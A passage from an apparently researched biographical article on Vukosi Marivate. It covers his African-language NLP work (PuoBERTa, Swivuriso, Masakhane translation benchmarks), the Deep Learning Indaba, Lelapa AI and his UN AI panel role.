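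Their collection, PuoData, contains 4.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from government documents, children's books, the Bible, school materials and news. A second version of the model was also trained on JW300, a religious collection that was no longer openly available, for a total of 24.3 million tokens. Each version took about three days to train on a single graphics card.

The team tested the models on finding names of people, places and organisations, labelling words by part of speech, and sorting news by topic. For the news test, the researchers used 4,867 articles from Botswana's government newspaper that two Setswana experts had labelled, compared with 219 headlines in 2020. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all the correct answers that it finds.

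| Model | Names | Parts of speech | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuoBERTa | 78.2 | 83.4 | 62.9 |
| PuoBERTa with JW300 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 65.4 |
| Earlier Setswana model (NCHLT) | 74.2 | 82.3 | 60.3 |
| AfroXLMR-large, multilingual | 89.4 | 83.0 | Not tested |

PuoBERTa beat the earlier Setswana model on all three tests, but a multilingual model scored well above it on names. On news, a simple word-counting method scored 56.2, less than seven points below PuoBERTa. Adding JW300 made the training text more than five times as large but raised the scores by only 0.7 to 2.7 points, perhaps because religious text is a poor match for news.

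Newer projects cover more languages at once. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) presents an open text collection and a model for South African languages. The model generates text, whereas PuoBERTa fills in hidden words. Its best accuracy at labelling Setswana parts of speech was 5.6%, while AfroXLMR-large, which is the same type of model as PuoBERTa, again reached 83.0%. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose text generator from 2024 with 70 billion parameters, reached 52.2%. PuoBERTa's approach therefore did better on this task than the text generators tested, but the comparison did not include the strongest models of 2026.

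### COVID-19 data

During the pandemic, Marivate's group also built a public repository of South African COVID-19 data with a dashboard, and Marivate was writing about the data by April 2020. The repository is on GitHub, where by August 2026 other people had made 197 copies to work on, known as forks, and 257 had bookmarked it. TextAugment had more bookmarks, 443, but only 61 forks, which suggests that a larger share of the people interested in the COVID-19 repository worked with it directly. The counts do not show whether the repository influenced any public health decision.

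### African Next Voices

The group's largest dataset is Swivuriso, the South African part of African Next Voices, a project to record speech in African languages. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes about 3,000 hours of recordings in seven languages. Kayode Olaleye shared first authorship with Marivate. Several co-authors came from the company Way With Words and from SADiLaR, South Africa's centre for digital language resources. The Gates Foundation funded the project through a grant, and Meta contributed a gift. Partners in other countries included Maseno University in Kenya, Data Science Nigeria and RobotsMali.

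Most earlier South African datasets consisted of people reading aloud, which prepares speech systems poorly for ordinary conversation. Swivuriso contains both read and spontaneous speech. Teams of speakers wrote at least 2,000 prompts in each language and learned to ask questions that invite more than a one-word answer, such as "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" The topics included farming, health, finance and transport. Participants were paid to record themselves, mostly at home and for no more than 20 minutes at a time. Trained annotators then transcribed the recordings.

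The researchers used the data to train Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if the program adds enough words. The training reduced Whisper's rate for Setswana from 223% to 13%. In a separate experiment, they varied the amount of training speech.

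| Language | Hours recorded | Speakers | Error after 50 hours | Error after 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 503 | 482 | 31.70% | 22.79% |
| isiXhosa | 504 | 485 | 39.63% | 24.15% |
| Sesotho | 504 | 480 | 24.47% | 17.05% |
| Setswana | 502 | 487 | 20.09% | 13.26% |
| Xitsonga | 500 | 198 | 24.60% | 12.65% |
| Tshivenda | 251 | 104 | 17.64% | 14.00% |
| isiNdebele | 252 | 104 | 30.37% | 21.21% |

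The last column probably reflects less than 250 hours for Tshivenda and isiNdebele, since their public training sets contain only about 214 and 210 hours. Tshivenda had already reached 13.89% after 150 hours.

Marivate and his co-authors also compared Swivuriso with NCHLT, an older collection of read speech. A model trained on NCHLT had an error rate of 14% on similar recordings but 71% on Swivuriso. A model trained on Swivuriso had error rates of 24% on similar recordings and 29% on NCHLT. The researchers attributed the difference to the wider range of speech in Swivuriso. This is plausible, but the amount of speech may also have mattered, because both models trained for the same number of steps and Swivuriso's clips are about five times as long on average.

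The recordings do not represent all speakers equally. About two thirds of the clips come from people aged 18 to 29, and the Sesotho, Setswana and isiNdebele sets include no speakers over 60. Women recorded nearly four fifths of the isiNdebele clips. A health service that used the data would need to check how well its software worked for older patients.

Some of the measured errors are mistakes in the dataset. In one case the written prompt was partly in English, but the speaker translated it into isiZulu while reading. The model transcribed the isiZulu correctly, but this was counted as an error because the reference was in English, a mismatch that only someone who knows both languages would notice.

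Several of the authors also have their own projects. Seani Rananga, a lecturer at Pretoria, wrote a doctoral thesis at North-West University on detecting misinformation in isiZulu and Sepedi, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *NWU PhD Study Extends AI Misinformation Detection Into isiZulu and Sepedi*.

### "Beyond the symbols"

Marivate explained the reasoning behind these projects in his inaugural address as a professor, "Beyond the symbols: Natural language processing as an adaptive problem". The University of Pretoria's account, *Beyond the symbols*, dates the address to 26 August 2024, but the year is probably wrong because the account also quotes him on attendance at the 2025 Deep Learning Indaba.

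He argued that the shortage of African-language data has historical as well as technical causes. Colonialism lowered the status of local languages, and they now make up 0.02% of internet content, compared with 53% for English. He likened the problem to credit-card debt, which costs more to pay off the longer it is left. A better algorithm alone would not solve it, because people also have to produce the data, decide who may use it, and want the resulting tools.

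Marivate therefore proposed that researchers first make the most of existing data, as TextAugment does, and then collect more, as African Next Voices does. He wanted them to protect the data and the people it comes from, for example through fairer licences. He also wanted them to build research communities and make tools available for people to use. He used "adaptive" to mean that language systems should change along with the languages and communities they serve.

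The university's account of the address does not mention his earlier field, reinforcement learning, though the word might suggest it because programs in that field adapt to rewards. The clearest link between his work in the two fields is practical, since in both he has worked on what can be learned from limited data and how to tell whether a system works.

### The shortage of people to check models

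Marivate returned to evaluation in May 2026 with *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, his most substantial recent paper on method, which he wrote alone. He argues that researchers can now build language models faster than qualified people can check them. Judging whether a generated answer is fluent, accurate and culturally appropriate takes someone who knows the language deeply, and for many languages few such people are available. Those who do the work often receive little pay or credit.

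He divides the field's recent history into three periods. From 2014 to 2018, researchers hoped models could transfer what they learned from English to other languages. From 2019 to 2022, they produced many benchmarks, or standard tests, often with little involvement from speakers. Since 2023, models that generate free text have made checking much harder. Of Africa's 2,144 languages, he counts at least 150 with any speech recognition, 64 in a major benchmark, and 20 in a regional language model.

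In 2024, Abdulmumin, Marivate and others had native speakers correct the Hausa, Sepedi, Xitsonga and isiZulu portions of FLORES, a widely used translation test. Before these corrections, a model could lose marks for a good translation because the reference translation was wrong.

Marivate considers several remedies. One is to have a language model do the judging, but he warns that such judges have the same gaps in their training data as the models under test. Another, item response theory, comes from educational testing and helps researchers decide which test items deserve an annotator's time. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ gets an item right is

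$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Take two models with abilities of 0 and 1, and items with $a = 2$. On an item of difficulty 0.5, their chances of success are 27% and 73%, so the result says a lot about which is better. On an item of difficulty −3, both succeed more than 99% of the time, and an annotator who checks their answers learns almost nothing. The catch, as Marivate notes, is that estimating $a$ and $b$ takes an initial set of human judgements, which the languages with the fewest resources lack.

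The paper is a selective review, which Marivate says draws most heavily on African work and his own experience. It contains no count of qualified annotators or of the hours that evaluation requires. His figures show that tests cover few languages, but a lack of money or interest could also explain this. Better models could weaken part of the argument by becoming reliable judges in more languages, although people would still have to verify their reliability. He advises researchers to build one carefully checked dataset that meets a local need before collecting millions of unchecked sentences for a global ranking.

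### AfriDSAI

Marivate is the founding director of AfriDSAI, which brings together researchers from different disciplines at the University of Pretoria. BusinessTech's *Business Talk* (2026) lists the institute's aims as developing AI methods for African conditions, designing systems with communities, and helping African researchers become leaders in the field. In the University of Pretoria's *Our Impact*, the institute describes itself as a permanent home for work that began in African research communities. Permanence matters because short grants rarely pay to maintain a dataset after the first publication.

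In *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally*, Google announced US$1 million in research funding for AfriDSAI and the same amount for an institute at Wits. According to IT-Online, the money supports fellowships for master's, doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and research on health, farming, language and climate. It also supports work on the ethical use of AI.

AfriDSAI's output is still hard to separate from DSFSI's. Marivate's 2026 paper lists both, and the Swivuriso paper lists AfriDSAI as an affiliation for him and Chijioke Okorie, who leads the university's Data Science Law Lab. But DSFSI hosts the speech data, which the Gates Foundation and Meta funded. The fellowships will be a better measure of what the institute adds once the researchers they support begin to publish.

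## Deep Learning Indaba, Masakhane, Lelapa AI and public advisory roles

Outside the university, Marivate helped start the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly meeting; Masakhane, a research network; and Lelapa AI, a company. Masakhane began as a workshop at the Indaba. Marivate and Benjamin Rosman, another of the Indaba's first organisers, later co-founded Lelapa AI with four other people.

### Deep Learning Indaba

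The Deep Learning Indaba is a week of lectures, coding sessions and talks that aims to strengthen machine learning in Africa. "Indaba" is an isiZulu word for a gathering to discuss important matters, and deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Shakir Mohamed and Ulrich Paquet, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, had both hoped to bring a major international conference to South Africa. Paquet recalled in SIGMM Records' *The Deep Learning Indaba Report* that they were at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in late 2016 when they decided to organize something the following year.

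Their best argument also came from NIPS. In *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, Mohamed (2017) reported that no paper accepted there in 2016 had an author at an African research institution, and that the African total was still zero going back ten years. American institutions had more than 1,000 authors in 2016. Mohamed acknowledged that the count left out rejected papers, other conferences and Africans working abroad. India had also had no papers in 2006 but had since come to average about 20 authors a year, so a country could change its position within a decade.

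The first Indaba took place in Johannesburg in September 2017. Marivate, then at the CSIR, was one of eight organisers, along with Mohamed, Paquet, Rosman, Stephan Gouws, Willie Brink, Richard Klein and Nyalleng Moorosi, his colleague on the crime project. The podcast TWIML called him "a co-organizer" in 2018, and the Deep Learning Indaba's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) calls him "Co-founder and Trustee". "Co-organizer" and "co-founder" are compatible, since the people who organised the first meeting also founded the institution, although the original idea seems to have come mainly from Mohamed and Paquet. His role as trustee is less certain, because the report's list of the executive board includes him without that title but marks five other members as trustees.

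| Year | Place | People attending in person |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Johannesburg, South Africa | Almost 300 |
| 2018 | Stellenbosch, South Africa | 650 |
| 2024 | Senegal | More than 600 |
| 2025 | Kigali, Rwanda | 988 |

The 2018 figure comes from an encyclopedia article, *Deep Learning Indaba*, and the others from the organisation's own reports. Attendance in 2024 was about the same as in 2018, so most of the recent growth came in a single year. The organisers chose Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos for the August 2026 Indaba. Its theme was "Sovereign Intelligence", by which they meant Africa's ability to build and understand its own systems and look after its own data.

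Almost 3,000 people applied for the 2025 meeting, and the organisers gave 390 travel grants. They also published peer-reviewed proceedings in full for the first time, accepting 19 of about 95 papers. A year-round mentorship programme made 135 pairings in 2025. Volunteers do most of the work, and no donor provides as much as 15% of the budget.

Local groups hold their own events under the name IndabaX. They send the Indaba a proposal with a budget, and successful groups receive an average of $2,000. In 2025 the Indaba chose groups in 47 countries. Events went ahead in 44 of them, and about 6,000 people attended. At the average grant, these events cost the Indaba about $88,000, or roughly $15 per person.

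The organisers say they have not yet measured the Indaba's long-term effects systematically. Participants who answered a survey gave it 4.5 out of 5 for shaping their ideas about study and careers, but those who enjoyed the week may have been more likely to respond. The organisers plan to survey alumni again after six and twelve months. This should show more about their careers, but the organisers would need to compare them with unsuccessful applicants to separate the Indaba's effect from the talent of the people it selects.

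### The Masakhane community and the Masakhane Research Foundation

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "let us build together" in isiZulu, began as one of the Indaba's workshops. It is a network of people who work on NLP for African languages, and anyone can join. By late 2020 it had more than 400 participants in at least 20 countries.

The Masakhane Research Foundation is a separate organisation in Kilifi, Kenya, that can receive grants and employ staff. In September 2025 it received a commitment of almost $5 million for 40 months of work on language models and tools, according to the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). The Masakhane foundation runs the African Languages Hub, which plans to develop data and models for more than 50 languages and aims to reach a billion Africans by 2029. That target looks very ambitious, since the Hub also has to collect much of its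 own data.

Marivate's title at Masakhane is harder to check than his title at the Indaba. The Carnegie Endowment's *Vukosi Marivate* calls him a co-founder of the Foundation, while the United Nations' *Panel Members* calls him a co-founder of Masakhane. Neither distinguishes between the two bodies. Brown CS's *George Konidaris Cofounds Lelapa AI To Develop Homegrown African AI* (2023) calls Jade Abbott, a South African engineer, the founder of Masakhane and Marivate a co-founder. Masakhane's own description of the Hub lists Kathleen Siminyu as the Foundation's board chair and Chenai Chair as the Hub's leader, but names no founders. The evidence for his title therefore comes from profiles, which often draw on information from their subjects. He was clearly involved early, since he co-wrote both papers in which the community described its work in 2020.

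### Participatory research on translation

The longer of these papers, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), sets out the community's method. Its first listed author is the symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic and stands for the whole of Masakhane. Nearly 50 names follow in reverse alphabetical order of first names, so Marivate's place near the top doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

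A translation system needs writers, translators, people who choose texts for the dataset, engineers who train the model, and evaluators who judge its output. For English and French, all these people exist and can work together, but engineers working on a language such as Fon or Dendi often don't speak it, so they cannot tell whether the data are sound or the translations make sense.

In participatory research, speakers of the language take part in every stage, including choosing what to study, rather than only supplying data as in ordinary crowdsourcing. Masakhane required no qualifications, and people could change roles. A teacher might join to get school materials translated, then learn to train a model. Members met weekly by video and voted on agendas. Beginners followed tutorials to train a translation model on Google Colab, which runs programs on Google's computers through a web browser.

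Some participants built new datasets. A Nigerian group translated their own writing, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. In all, 33 people contributed 46 benchmarks, each with a trained model and a test score. Most were for translation from English into 39 African languages. The models were trained mainly on JW300, a collection of religious texts that Marivate's group later used for one version of PuoBERTa.

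To find out how the models coped with other subjects, 11 volunteers checked 707 translations in nine languages within ten days, often with help from family and friends. Some came from a survey about COVID-19 and others from TED talks. The volunteers corrected each machine translation, and the researchers measured how much they had changed:

$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{number of words in the corrected translation}}$$

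A score of 0.25 means one edit for every four words. The Yoruba translations of the COVID-19 survey scored 0.09, so the volunteer left them almost untouched. The Dendi translations scored 1.11, which amounts to a complete rewrite. The researchers also computed BLEU, the overlap score, between each machine translation and its corrected version.

| Language | Training examples | BLEU, religious text | BLEU, COVID-19 survey | BLEU, TED talks |
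|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | Not tested |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | Not tested |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | Not tested | 7.9 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 and 26.6 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | Not tested |
| Kiswahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | Not tested | 60.5 |

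Nekoto and colleagues concluded that the religious test generally made the models look better than they were, except for Yoruba. By their own figures, Shona and Kiswahili are exceptions too. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the religious test used independent human translations, while the volunteers started from the machine's own wording, which tends to raise scores. A fall from the religious test to the volunteers' test, such as Dendi's from 22.3 to 0.3, is therefore stronger evidence than a rise.

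Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data and similar scores on religious text, but Igbo scored 74 points lower on the COVID-19 survey. The researchers attributed Igbo's low score to its many dialects. The model mixed them, and the volunteer had to settle on one. A lenient Yoruba judge could also explain part of the gap. Only Hausa had two independent judges, and their sentence scores had a modest rank correlation of 0.56.

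The study shows that volunteers can quickly produce benchmarks and human evaluations in languages that had few or none. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show that they do this better than paid specialists. The method also depends on people who are able to work unpaid, a weakness Marivate addressed in his 2026 paper on the shortage of annotators.

### Lelapa AI

Lelapa AI is a Johannesburg company whose name means "home" in Sesotho and Setswana. Marivate founded it with five others: Pelonomi Moiloa, his co-author on *Catching Crime*; Abbott; Rosman and Pravesh Ranchod, who ran an AI laboratory at Wits; and George Konidaris, a roboticist at Brown University who had advised the first Indaba. Brown CS dates the founding to February 2023, which may have been the public launch. iAfrica gives December 2022 and mentions only Moiloa and Abbott. Those two have run the company day to day, Moiloa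 as chief executive and Abbott initially as chief operating officer.

An older World Economic Forum biography lists Marivate as Lelapa AI's chief technology officer, but the company's *The Team Building the Future of Resource-Efficient AI* now gives that post to Abbott and lists Marivate as "CIO", without spelling out the abbreviation. Rosman is chief scientist and Konidaris is an adviser.

*Lelapa Brings AI Talent Back to Africa* reports that the company raised $2.5 million from investors including Mozilla Ventures, Atlantica Ventures and Google's Jeff Dean, who invested privately. OfferZen's *About Lelapa AI* puts the round at $2.7 million. Either sum is small for a company that trains its own models, which helps to explain why it emphasizes using little data and computing power.

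Lelapa sells language software to businesses and non-profit organisations. Its first product, Vulavula, transcribes and translates speech and text, picks out names, and detects what a customer wants. A bank could use it to sort requests in isiZulu. Lelapa has also worked on a translation service that connects mothers with health workers, and on data mining for Open Restitution Africa, which seeks the return of African artefacts from museums abroad.

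Its best-known model, InkubaLM, came out in 2024. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* lists eleven authors for it, with Atnafu Lambebo Tonja first and Moiloa, Abbott, Marivate and Rosman last. The model has 0.4 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns. At two bytes each, they take up about 0.8 gigabytes, compared with 16 for a model with 8 billion, so InkubaLM can run on modest equipment. Its developers trained it from scratch on isiXhosa, isiZulu, Kiswahili, Hausa and Yoruba, instead of adapting a model that had already learned mostly from English.

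InkubaLM's small size seems to limit its performance severely. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) tested it on AfriXNLI, which presents two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%. InkubaLM averaged 32.9%, and even in its five training languages it scored only between 33.2% and 34.0%, so without further training for the task it showed no sign of understanding the sentences. However, the test used English instructions, and a small model may fail to follow instructions even when it has learned something about a language. Further training on one narrow task might give better results.

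### Who benefits from African language data

In a March 2026 interview with BusinessTech, Marivate argued that African data, languages and social realities should shape AI worldwide. He had already called for fairer licences in his inaugural address. Moiloa, Lelapa's chief executive, put the economic argument more bluntly in Context's *African tech startups take aim at AI 'colonialism'*, comparing data to the raw materials that outsiders once took from Africa, processed and sold back. Lelapa has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the large foreign companies that collect such data.

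Marivate's own projects have often favoured openness. Masakhane publicly released its benchmarks, models and code in 2020. Contributors submitted benchmarks under their own names so that others could contact them and they would feel ownership of the work. Ownership in this sense means credit and a say in the research, but it does not give speakers a share of the profits if a company uses their data.

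Restrictions could secure that share but also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Masakhane's volunteers could build dozens of models because JW300 was free to use. By 2023 it was no longer openly available, so anyone starting a similar project would have had to find other texts. A student in Windhoek or Cotonou usually cannot pay for a licence or collect their own data, as a large company can.

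The best reply is that free data do not benefit everyone equally either. A company with enough computers and customers can earn far more from an open dataset than the people who recorded it. A licence could keep the data free for research and charge large commercial users, which would answer much of the objection. It would still be difficult to enforce, because it is hard to prove from a finished model which data it was trained on.

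### The United Nations panel on AI

Marivate's most prominent public role is his seat on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025 to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 places, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital technology office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. Guterres then proposed a list of 40, and the Assembly voted on it as a whole.

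The UN General Assembly appointed Marivate and the other members of its artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, while Ukraine objected to the Russian member's links with a state-owned bank. Neither objection concerned Marivate, whose term runs until February 2029. He is the only South African on the panel and one of eight members listed under African countries.

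The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. According to the United Nations (2026) announcement, the main warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do, and that by the time the evidence of harm is clear, it may be too late to act. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

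The announcement credits the report to the panel as a whole, without attributing any part of it to Marivate. The Deep Learning Indaba still cites his seat as evidence that African perspectives are shaping the global debate. The seat gives him a chance to influence the panel's conclusions, but does not show that he has.

### Other advisory roles

| Body | What it does | Marivate's role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
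| UN scientific panel on AI | Assesses research on AI for governments | Member | Current, until February 2029 |
| Partnership on AI | Brings companies, researchers and civil society together on responsible AI | Board of directors | Dates unclear |
| Lacuna Fund | Pays for datasets in under-served regions and languages | Steering committee | Current in an undated biography |
| Africa AI Council | Advises on AI development through the Smart Africa alliance | Member | Dates unclear |
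| Council on Higher Education | Advises South Africa's government on universities and oversees their quality | Member | Dates unclear |

The Lacuna Fund biography, *Dr. Vukosi Marivate*, still calls him an associate professor, so the role may have ended since. He also advised on an African Union white paper on AI.

Marivate holds many positions in a small field, and his roles sometimes overlap. The same biography lists him as a chief investigator at Masakhane, and the Lacuna Fund has paid for projects that a manager at Masakhane oversaw. This does not show that Marivate took part in those funding decisions. Committees can avoid the problem by having members withdraw when their own organisations apply. His university and company work also overlap. Jenalea Rajab, for example, co-wrote both his group's collection of government texts and the InkubaLM paper. The UN panel explicitly requires members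 to serve in a personal capacity, independently of any government, company or institution.
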